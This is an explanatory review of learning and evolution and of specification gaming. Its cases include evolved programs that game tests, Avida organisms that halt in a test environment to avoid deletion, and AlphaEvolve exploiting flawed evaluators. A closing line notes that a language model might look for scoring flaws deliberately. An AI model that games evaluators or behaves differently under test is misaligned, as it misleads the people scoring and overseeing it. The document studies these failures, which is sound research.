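Hinton and Nowlan conclude that a learning trial can be almost as useful to the search as producing and testing a new organism. The benefit depends on a trial taking much less effort than producing an organism. Twenty generations produce only 20,000 organisms, but these can make up to 20 million trials, whereas blind search needs about a million random genomes on average. An engineer who could test a genome as easily as an organism makes a learning trial would gain nothing from learning on this problem.

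### The Baldwin effect

In the Baldwin effect, learning influences evolution by changing which genomes selection favours. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed it in 1896, as did Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Organisms that can learn a useful trait leave more offspring, and those that have less of it to learn may leave more still. Over generations, genes can therefore come to specify what earlier organisms had to learn. This differs from Lamarck's theory, in which parents pass on traits they have acquired, because learning never alters the genes.

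Genes may not completely replace learning. In the model, going from six question marks to five raises fitness by about 3%, but removing the last one raises it by only 0.1%. About 30% of the genes in Belew's simulation were still question marks after 500 generations, and Houghton puts the figure at about 45%. Without mutation, the model also cannot restore a 1 that chance has removed from the whole population.

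Better learning weakens selection further by shrinking the differences in fitness between organisms. With 1,000 trials per life, an organism with eight question marks is almost twice as fit as one with ten, but with 10,000 trials it is only 8% fitter. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found a similar trade-off in a population of simulated agents. Learning kept agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but it also hid badly adapted agents from selection.

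Processes other than learning can also make partial solutions valuable. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation, so that a group of four succeeds if, for each of the 20 positions, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly from six to 16 and then much more slowly. When each member has 16 right genes, the probability that all four lack the right gene at a given position is 0.2^4, or 0.0016. The group then succeeds about 97% of the time, so further improvement brings little benefit.

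Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that they chose an extreme case. The effect matters only where evolution would have difficulty without learning, and they leave open whether natural fitness landscapes are like that. A biologist who thinks evolution already has a smooth path to most useful traits has little need of the effect to explain them.

### Inheriting a way to judge

An organism in this model has to recognise the right setting when it finds it, but Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the experimenters did this for it. An animal has to evaluate its own actions. It may learn how to do so, but that learning also needs an evaluation to guide it, so at least one evaluation must be innate.

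Selection gives only one score per lifetime, the number of offspring. The senses provide information continuously, but *Learning and evolution* explains that this information shows only indirectly how well the animal is doing. Evolution can solve this problem by producing a mechanism that turns sensations into rewards.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) tested whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each agent in their artificial world inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions, and the other evaluated its situation and used the result to train the first. If the evaluation network gives a low value when health falls, an agent that gets hurt becomes less likely to repeat what it did. An agent with the opposite evaluation would learn to seek injury and would probably die before reproducing. Selection therefore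 acts on the evaluation network indirectly, by removing agents whose evaluations teach them harmful behaviour.

Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two. This makes sense because evolution alone leaves an agent stuck with the actions it inherits, while learning alone cannot correct a bad evaluation.

However, the evaluation was fairly easy to evolve. Batali and Grundy note that the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. An evaluation that simply rose with both would have been a good guide.

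Batali and Grundy made the problem harder by giving agents no hint about which features of the world affected fitness. Their three worlds each had 16 states and four actions. With some combinations of world and agent, the populations evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve behaviour, and good behaviour gradually became innate, as Baldwin had predicted. Other combinations did not show this.

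The evolved evaluations also tended to be wrong in systematic ways, and the errors often helped. One of the worlds shows why selection can tolerate errors. Its states are numbered 0 to 15, and an action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the current number, with 0 following 15. An agent earns a point in states 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 and loses one in every multiple of three. Suppose its evaluation rises from 0 to 14 and ranks 15 lowest. This wrongly rates state 12 above state 2. But an agent that always moved to the state it rated highest would reach 14 in at most five moves, stay there, and earn a point at every step. An accurate evaluation would save it only a few moves.

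### When the best reward is not fitness

According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), evolution determines what agents learn by changing their internal reward function, while learning adjusts their behaviour within a lifetime. The paper proposes a reward designed to make agents maximise their evolutionary fitness. However, a limited learner can become fitter when it is rewarded for something other than fitness.

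In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched through many possible reward functions and measured the fitness of simple learners that used them. In one example, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another, and it could not eat while thirsty. Its fitness counted only the time it spent not hungry, but the best reward function they found also depended on whether it was thirsty.

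A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the food is eight steps from the water, each meal prevents hunger for one step, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink. An agent that knows the way has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. A newborn agent that wanders for 50 steps before it finds the food has a 0.5% chance. If the reward is fitness itself, about 199 of the newborn's first 200 drinks earn no reward, so it has little reason to learn to drink.

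Adding a reward for not being thirsty solves this problem because the agent receives it immediately after drinking. The agent soon learns to drink, spends more of its time able to eat, and so has more chances to discover what food does. A perfect planner would not need the extra reward, since it could work out that drinking would let it eat.

The extra reward must not be too large. Suppose each step without hunger earns 1 and each step without thirst earns x. An agent that stays by the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.91x per step, because it is not thirsty for 10 steps in every 11. Another agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back. If thirst returns before it reaches the food, it turns round early.

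| Average for each drink | Steps |
|---|---|
| Not thirsty | 10.0 |
| Eating (part of the time not thirsty) | 4.3 |
| Walking back | 5.7 |
| Drinking | 1.0 |
| Whole trip | 16.7 |

This agent earns 4.3/16.7 + (10/16.7)x, or about 0.26 + 0.60x per step. It earns more than the agent by the water only if x is below about 0.83. If x is larger, an agent that learns to maximise its reward will stay by the water and never eat. A slower learner needs a stronger hint, so the best value of x depends on the learner as well as the world.

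### Evolving a starting point

Evolution can also affect learning by setting the weights a network starts with. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained every network in each generation briefly by gradient descent, then scored it. The highest-scoring networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights from before training, with random noise added. Learning could therefore affect later generations only by determining which networks reproduced.

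On a pole-balancing task, the evolved network kept the pole up for 5.3 time steps on average, no better than an untrained network. Ordinary gradient descent and an ordinary genetic algorithm both reached the maximum of 1,000 steps. On a second task, matching items such as "canary" with their attributes, performance again did not improve over 4,000 generations. But the evolved networks had become much faster to train, needing 148 passes through the data to reach a set standard, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

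The paper presents this tenfold difference as computational support for the Baldwin effect, but selection may not have caused all of it. The initial weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, this noise alone would spread the weights to a standard deviation of about 0.63, roughly 11 times their original spread. Networks with very small starting weights often learn slowly, so random drift could have sped up their learning. Adding the same noise while choosing parents at random would test this.

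The journal assessed the study as useful but its evidence as incomplete, and one reviewer asked how much selection contributed to the results. Another reviewer identified the method as a rediscovery of earlier ones, including a 2018 method named after the Baldwin effect. The paper also wrongly describes Hinton and Nowlan's model as passing learned connections to offspring.

Evolving this speed-up took 40 million passes, with 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each network over 4,000 generations. Each later network needs about 1,450 fewer passes, so evolution would reduce the total only after about 28,000 networks had used the result, unless the same starting point also helped with other tasks.

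### Evolving the learning rule

Shen (2025), in *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, used genetic programming to evolve formulas that replaced the gradients in neural network training. The successful formulas closely approximated the real gradient calculations. Shen describes this as the first quantitative evidence that gradient descent can arise by evolution. The experiment started with networks whose weights a formula could adjust, so it supports the narrower conclusion that selection for successful training can produce gradient-like rules in a system that can already use them.

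Researchers have also recently evolved whole optimisers that learn. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) began with a simple program in which a neural network learns to control an evolutionary search while it runs. Language-model agents rewrote this program over 100 rounds, and could also edit their own instructions. The paper reports that the resulting optimisers beat the best human-designed ones on three kinds of problem.

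To save computing time, each new version trained for only five passes before scoring, while the final one trained for 20. Selection therefore favoured optimisers that learn well in five passes, which might not be the best after 20. Midler and Vazquez also selected on performance after a fixed amount of training. In both cases, how long the learner trains determines what evolution selects for.

### What the evolved agents pursue

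In these experiments, an agent's inner standard of success can differ from the criterion used to select it, even when selection works as the designer intended. The agent that values not being thirsty has that reward because agents with it ate more, not because the test was badly designed.

Moving the food shows the difference. Suppose selection has settled on x = 0.5 with the food eight steps away. Making the trip earns about 0.56 per step and staying by the water earns 0.45, so the agent learns to make the trip. If the food is 20 steps away, the trip earns only about 0.31. A newborn agent with the same inherited reward would then learn to stay by the water. Its fitness would fall to zero, and better learning would only make it settle there sooner.

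Whether such a reward is a represented goal depends on how the agent uses it. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network trained the action network, which could then select actions without using the evaluation network. Batali and Grundy consider some of their agents goal-directed only in a very limited sense, because these agents predict only the next moment. A planner that used the same evaluation to compare future situations would be a much clearer case of an agent with a represented goal.

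A goal may also disappear when behaviour becomes innate. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some traits that genes now specify were once behavioural goals of an organism's ancestors. An organism born with all 20 connections right would not need to recognise the right setting, so selection would stop preserving that ability.

The experiments do not show how likely evolution is to produce agents with goals, because Ackley and Littman gave every agent an evaluation network, and Singh and his colleagues gave every agent a reward function. Selection or search determined only what counted as good or rewarding. The worlds were also so simple that an agent had few ways to get reward without gaining fitness. People have far more ways to do so, which is one reason their relation to reproductive success is harder to interpret.

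## Case reports of evolved designs and exploited scoring rules

In those worlds, agents could pursue something other than fitness even though the experimenters measured what they meant to measure. In another experiment on learning, the test was flawed. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lives which objects are food and which are poison. They rewarded or punished each network for what it ate, and changed which objects were edible in every generation so that no network could inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat every second object without telling food from poison. The researchers fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

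This is one of 32 cases that Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They requested stories through the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and made the people whose stories they chose co-authors. The cases fall into four kinds: scoring rules that didn't capture what the designer wanted, software or hardware bugs that raised the score, valid solutions that went beyond what the designer expected, and results that resemble something in nature.

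### High scores without the intended result

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, some with a somersault. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which falling turns into speed. If a 20-metre pole topples without slipping, its middle moves 10 metres sideways, an average of one metre per second over the ten seconds. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before he began measuring.

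Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and he had to change his scoring rule more than once. He first scored the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times higher, and each of these had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air. A tower could no longer score well by standing still, but a long body still helped because upturning a pole raises its foot by about the pole's length.

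GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software. The user supplies a broken program and a set of tests, and candidate repairs that pass more tests have more offspring. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved repair made the program return an empty list every time. This passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order, and the tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

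In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. A random change caused one candidate to delete those files. Every candidate then received a perfect score, including programs that were still plainly broken. The deletion gave that candidate no advantage over the others, so selection had not favoured it for deleting the files.

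In a case from 1997, Robert Feldt wanted to evolve software that brings an aircraft to a quick, smooth stop on an aircraft carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The solutions relied on a bug in the simulator. They created a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. The simulator therefore recorded no stress, although a real aircraft would have experienced an enormous force.

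The collection contains many more cases of this kind:

| What was scored | What evolved | Why it scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Wins at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A player that placed its piece extremely far away | Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited |
| Points in the video game Q*bert | A player that finished the first level in a particular sequence | A bug stopped the game from moving on and kept adding points, up to nearly a million against an earlier record of about 24,000 |
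| Performance of a system of lenses | A design twice as good as the supposed best, with one lens over 20 metres thick | The specification allowed it |
| Low energy in an arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at a single point | The physicists' model did not rule this out |

### Surprising results that worked

The same kind of search also produced solutions that the designers were glad to have. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep walking after damage. Their grid sorted gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground. One simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which filled the cell for 0% on all six legs. The researchers had assumed that this cell would stay empty.

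Watson and Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small physical robots, and scored the robots for reaching a light. They expected a well-known design in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel, so the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. Many robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops that drifted towards it. Spinning also worked at higher speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

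Tom Ray's Tierra, an early system of self-copying programs, evolved parasites that resembled those in biology. They had lost their own copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so a program could reproduce faster by leaving out instructions it could borrow. Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but parasites and defences against them appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

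### A circuit that used more than its wires

Most of these cases took place in simulation, where a high score may come from a fault in the simulator. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, avoided this by testing every candidate on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array, whose cells a computer can reconfigure. A genome of 1,800 bits set what each of 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

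The circuit had no clock, which would have made the task easy, and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

To score a circuit, the computer played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output:

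fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × Σ i(1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × Σ i(10 kHz bursts)|

Here i is the output voltage added up over one burst, so the score is high when the circuit's average output differs between the tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal, but Thompson found that he needed both because without them, small measurement errors gave a little credit to circuits that merely copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on those circuits. An earlier scoring rule, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed because it gave no credit for the small improvements that lead to a working circuit.

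Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each takes about 14 days over 5,000 generations, and the whole run took two to three weeks. The best circuit of the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best was still mostly copying the input. By about generation 4,100, the output was clean and changed with no visible delay when the tone changed.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values, one at a time, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit less reliable, and fixing one of them degraded it severely. He suggested they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally design such chips so that cells influence one another only through the intended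 connections, because the design would otherwise be too complicated to work out on paper. The genetic algorithm had no such restriction because it measured only what each circuit did.

The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C temperature range of the run. Outside that range, at 23.5°C and 43.0°C, its output became unsteady. When Thompson moved the best circuit to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

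Lehman and colleagues describe Thompson's circuit more dramatically, as one that worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. The original measurements show that it depended on particular silicon and worked over a limited range of temperatures, which is still a serious fault in a component meant for mass production. The circuit did what Thompson wanted under the conditions he tested, but he scored candidates on one patch of one chip in one room, so nothing in the scoring favoured a circuit that would work elsewhere. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only a circuit that worked on all of them would score well.

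### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three small satellites, each about half a metre across. An antenna had to weigh under 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, and work over a wide range of angles at two frequencies. A contractor hired by the mission designed a conventional antenna with four helical wires. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an alternative, which allows an unusually direct comparison between an evolved design and a conventional one.

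In their first system, a genome was a tree of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". A program built each antenna in simulation and scored it by a product of three penalties, which the search tried to make as small as possible:

F = VSWR penalty × gain error × gain outliers

VSWR, the voltage standing wave ratio, rises with the share of the signal that the antenna reflects instead of transmitting. The gain terms measure how far the signal falls short of its target at the angles that matter, and count the angles where it is below the minimum. The mission required a VSWR below 1.2 at one frequency and 1.5 at the other. The penalty stopped falling at 1.1, so lowering VSWR further did not improve an antenna's score.

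The first evolved antenna had four identical arms and met the requirements. Then NASA changed the orbit, so the antenna also had to work directly overhead, where a symmetrical four-armed design has no signal. The team switched to a single arm and adjusted the scoring rule. The score did not include ease of manufacture, so they also changed the encoding to exclude branching wires, which had proved difficult to build precisely. They had a new antenna in less than a month.

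Linden and colleagues report these measurements for pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite:

| Antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, against about five for the conventional one. All these figures come from the team that evolved it, and the team's papers differ on how well it performed. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, call the first evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, write that they "outperformed" it. The difference may depend on which measurements the team emphasised. The satellites flew from March to June 2006 with both evolved and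 conventional antennas, so the flight shows that the evolved design was good enough to use, but not which design was better.

This case went well partly because the requirements were easy to state in numbers and the simulator was accurate. The team also built the chosen design and confirmed its performance in a test chamber. According to a bibliographer's note on the paper by Hornby and colleagues, the program randomly varied each design to imitate manufacturing errors and used the worst score. Thompson proposed something similar for his circuit.

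### Why unintended solutions evolve

Selection depends only on a candidate's score. If one creature falls over and another walks, but both reach the same speed, they leave the same number of offspring on average. Sims had walking in mind when he chose speed as the measure, but the program picked parents by speed alone.

Which solution appears first depends on how easily mutation and crossover can produce it. Suppose one random genome in a thousand makes a tower that falls over, and one in a million makes a creature that walks. A tower will appear before a walker 99.9% of the time. If the first walkers are clumsy and score less than the towers, selection removes them before they can improve. When Watson and Ficici analysed their light-seeking robots, they found that genomes for spinning filled a very large part of the search space, while the expected design needed a delicate balance and filled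 a tiny part. The spinning robots happened to be useful, but they evolved for the same reason as the falling towers.

Designers also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state, such as that a telescope lens should not be 20 metres thick. Adding the missing requirement removes one unintended solution, but there may be others. After the physicists changed their model so that carbon atoms could not share a single point, the search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

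Even with a perfect fitness function, a genome's success depends on its offspring's scores as well as its own. In genetic programming, programs tend to fill up with instructions that do nothing, which researchers call bloat. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions and every random change to one of them does damage. If it also has 80 useless instructions, four out of five single changes leave it unharmed. The padding doesn't raise the program's own score, but it makes its offspring more likely to keep that score. Lehman and colleagues describe this as evolution having its own "agenda". Bloated programs take longer to run, and they improve more slowly because most changes to them have no effect. In a related experiment, populations that could evolve their own mutation rate turned mutation off, which helped in the short term but prevented later adaptation.

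Like selection, reinforcement learning can exploit a scoring rule, as it did in the conciseness test. Systems in which a language model proposes the changes can too.

### Cheating without an intention to cheat

The behavior that looks most like deliberate deception evolved in Charles Ofria's experiment in Avida. He wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared dead in the test, so they weren't deleted, and then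 replicated quickly in the main environment.

Random mutation and deletion are enough to explain this. Among many mutants, a few happened to halt in response to those particular inputs. They survived the test, which deleted fast replicators that did not halt. Such an organism needs only an instruction that amounts to "if the input is this, halt", without any representation of the test, the experimenter or its own survival.

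Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but replication still sped up. Organisms evolved that sometimes skipped the tasks that made them replicate faster. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test as a slow replicator, and if it passed, it could still benefit from those tasks later. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication along each family line in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

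Most of the other artefacts contain even less that could count as a goal. The repaired sorting program always returns an empty list. Sims's towers received no input about their speed score, and an individual tower would not have started walking when he changed the test, because walking had to evolve in later generations. An agent with a represented goal of scoring highly, and a model of how the scoring worked, might respond to the same change by looking for another way to score. Closing a loophole is therefore a more complete remedy for a fixed behaviour than for such an agent, though behaviour that exploits a new loophole may still evolve over many generations.

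An exploit, like any other high score, does not by itself show that an agent represents a goal. But these cases do not rule out that some evolved agents exploit a test deliberately.

### How often this happens

The collection gives strong evidence that specification gaming occurs. The contributors described their own experiments, and in many cases they found the exact cause and removed it. For example, presenting objects in random order ended the trick of eating every second one, which confirmed that the networks had relied on the alternation. The cases also come from different decades, laboratories and types of problem, so one badly written program cannot account for them.

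The case reports don't show how often such surprises occur. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the ninety submissions can't be used to calculate a rate. Lehman and colleagues still conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and that its most frequent cause is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. The contributors are very experienced, so their opinion deserves some weight, but the collection can't confirm it. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised.

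The published literature, by contrast, leaves out many of these cases, because researchers usually correct the scoring rule and report only the final experiment. Other cases may go unnoticed. Feldt checked his simulator because the scores were implausibly good. If the same bug had made the braking look only 5% better, he might have taken it for ordinary progress.

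## Evolutionary systems that use language models to propose changes

The falling towers and the satellite antenna arose from random changes to a genome. Since 2023, researchers have also built evolutionary algorithms in which a large language model writes the changes. The genome in these systems is a computer program, which the model reads before editing. The model has learned from a great deal of text and code, so learned cognition now guides the variation, while selection still determines which programs survive.

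### From random mutation to written edits

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, the first well-known system of this kind, in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies instructions, some initial code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate and so acts as the fitness function. The system puts programs from a database into prompts, and language models generate modified code. The evaluator runs the new code, and only correct, high-ranking programs go into the database. To keep the database varied, the system uses separate populations or a grid like that of MAP-Elites.

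Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, reproduce a comparison of the two systems from the AlphaEvolve announcement:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from larger models | None | Yes |
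| What the model sees | Previous solutions only | Previous solutions, feedback and other context |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |

A language model's edits avoid much of the damage that random edits would do in Holland's FORTRAN example, because the model has learned the grammar of the programming language and can often identify what each part of the program is for.

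Using programs as genomes also changes which solutions the search tends to find. Suppose we want to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming any triangles or four-sided loops. A genome with one bit for each possible line would need 1,225 bits. The best solution, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a regular structure that a short program can describe. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs favours regular solutions like this one and avoids many irregular ones that are only local optima. This is the familiar advantage of a suitable encoding, and it should disappear when the best solution has no short description.

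### One cycle on circle packing

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A simple first program might put 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid. The gap between four of them has room for a 26th circle with a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, which makes the total 2.541. One cycle could then go as follows:

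1. The system picks this program as a parent. It builds a prompt from the problem statement, the program's code and its score, perhaps with other good programs and the user's advice.
2. The language model writes a changed version. Adjusting only the radii can't raise the total, because whatever some circles gain, others must lose at least as much. The model might therefore replace the fixed grid with a search that moves the centres slightly, calculates the best radii for the new positions, and keeps each move that raises the total.
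3. The evaluator runs the new program for a fixed time and checks the result. Each centre must be at least one radius from every side of the square, and any two centres must be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. If the arrangement passes, its score is the sum of all the radii.
4. If the new total is 2.60, say, the program enters the database and can become a parent. A program that crashes or produces overlapping circles does not.

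Even a good argument for an edit does not affect the score. If the model replaces the grid with a hexagonal pattern because such patterns pack circles densely, and the total falls to 2.52, the new program ranks below its parent.

AlphaEvolve reached a total of 2.63586 by repeating this cycle. According to Georgiev and colleagues, its packings improved on earlier records in the third decimal place, and others have since refined them further.

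### What the model already knows

On some problems the model hardly needed to search. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the function that comes closest to breaking the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a known result about how large a function's frequency components can be. It proposed the right answer, a bell curve, immediately or after one or two rounds. A conventional optimiser would have produced a list of numbers approximating a bell curve, without identifying the curve. The researchers attribute the speed to the model recognising the problem and recalling the result. Success on solved problems is therefore weak evidence that the system can solve new ones.

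They made recall harder in an experiment related to the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. They told AlphaEvolve only that a hidden scoring rule had something to do with number theory. It still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in that field, as useful, but its final bound of 0.938 was below the 0.9926 that mathematicians had reached with the same method in the nineteenth century.

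Advice in the prompt can also help, even if the scoring stays the same. One task was to find small Nikodym sets in a q-by-q grid. A set of points is a Nikodym set if, for every point in the grid, it contains almost all of some line through that point. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a construction leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, and it soon found such sets. For q near 10,000, q log q is roughly 92,000 and q^(3/2) is roughly one million. A basic genetic algorithm could not have used this information, because its mutation and selection do not depend on what a person knows to be possible.

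Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it. They estimated that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), by contrast, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many mathematical constructions have an obvious score, such as the size of a set, but in other sciences, working out what to score may be a large part of the research.

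### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics, using it in two ways. In search mode, each program in the population is itself a search method. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and it receives that object's score. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

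Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so what counts as a good program changes during a run. Programs that make large, exploratory changes score well early on, while those that make small refinements win later. The finished object may come from a chain of specialised programs, none of which could have produced it alone, which makes the process hard to interpret.

In generaliser mode, a program must solve the problem for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. One example, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to lay rectangular tiles on an n-by-n grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. A simple method needs 2n − 2 tiles, which is 4,048 for the competition's 2,025-by-2,025 grid. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which is 2,112 for this grid.

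AlphaEvolve found an optimal method for perfect squares but performed inconsistently on other sizes. The prompt was to find a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, so performance on those sizes determined which programs survived.

The table gives some results from across the 67 problems.

| Problem | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
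| Points on a 64-by-64 grid with no isosceles triangle (more is better) | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (less is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Volume of a rigid "sofa" that fits through a corridor with two turns (more is better) | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s in which adding up every d-th term, for any d, never gives a total beyond ±2 (more is better) | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |
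| A constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (more is better) | 1.5675 | 1.5080 without hints |

Other researchers had guessed that 112 points were possible on the grid but had not found such an arrangement after months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, with the advice that the best arrangement was probably almost symmetrical and had most of its points near the edges.

In most cases AlphaEvolve only matched the best known result. It also found no counterexamples to several conjectures, but this may be because the conjectures are true. In one experiment, the researchers used it to try to confirm their description of which pairs of numbers satisfy a certain inequality. Its examples indicated that the description left out some valid pairs, because the researchers had overlooked the effect of a condition in the problem. They then proposed two improved inequalities, which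 another mathematician later proved.

Unlike the "greatest hits" of digital evolution, this collection includes the failures, even on problems that the researchers tried only briefly. Anyone can check a finished construction without trusting the system that produced it. The results are therefore good evidence that AlphaEvolve can find new constructions. They are weaker evidence of how it would do on problems in general, because the researchers chose mostly problems that they could score numerically. They judge that the system excels where a new combination of standard ideas is enough, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

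### Exploited evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring instead of finding a real solution. One case involved networks of points and connections. A network's edge density is the share of possible connections it has, and its triangle density is the share of possible triangles. Mathematicians already knew the curve that gives the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density.

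AlphaEvolve had to rediscover the curve by supplying 100 networks. The evaluator plotted a point for each network, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and gave a better score for a smaller area underneath. Only the plotted points, not the lines between them, had to come from possible networks.

For example, the lowest possible triangle density in a network is 0% at an edge density of 1/2 and 22.2% at an edge density of 2/3. A straight line between these points gives 13.3% at an edge density of 0.6, but the true minimum there is about 14.2% because the curve bulges upwards between them. The evolved programs placed their points so that the lines cut off as much of the curve's bulges as possible. The resulting area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid solution.

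The researchers fixed the evaluator using two facts. Lowering the edge density never raises the minimum triangle density, and raising the edge density by x raises the minimum by at most 3x. Given only the two points above, these facts guarantee only that the minimum at an edge density of 0.6 is no higher than 22.2%, so the new evaluator uses that value. A gap between points now makes the score worse, and the search can improve the score only by supplying networks closer to the true curve. After this change, the search converged on the right answer.

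They noticed the fault because they knew the answer and saw that the score was too good. In another case, the system repeatedly proposed highly irregular functions for which the evaluator's method calculated areas incorrectly, again producing impossibly high scores. On an open problem, mathematicians can guard against less obvious flaws by checking the final result with a slower, more exact method.

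Unlike random mutation, a language model might also look for such flaws deliberately, since it can reason about how a scoring program works.

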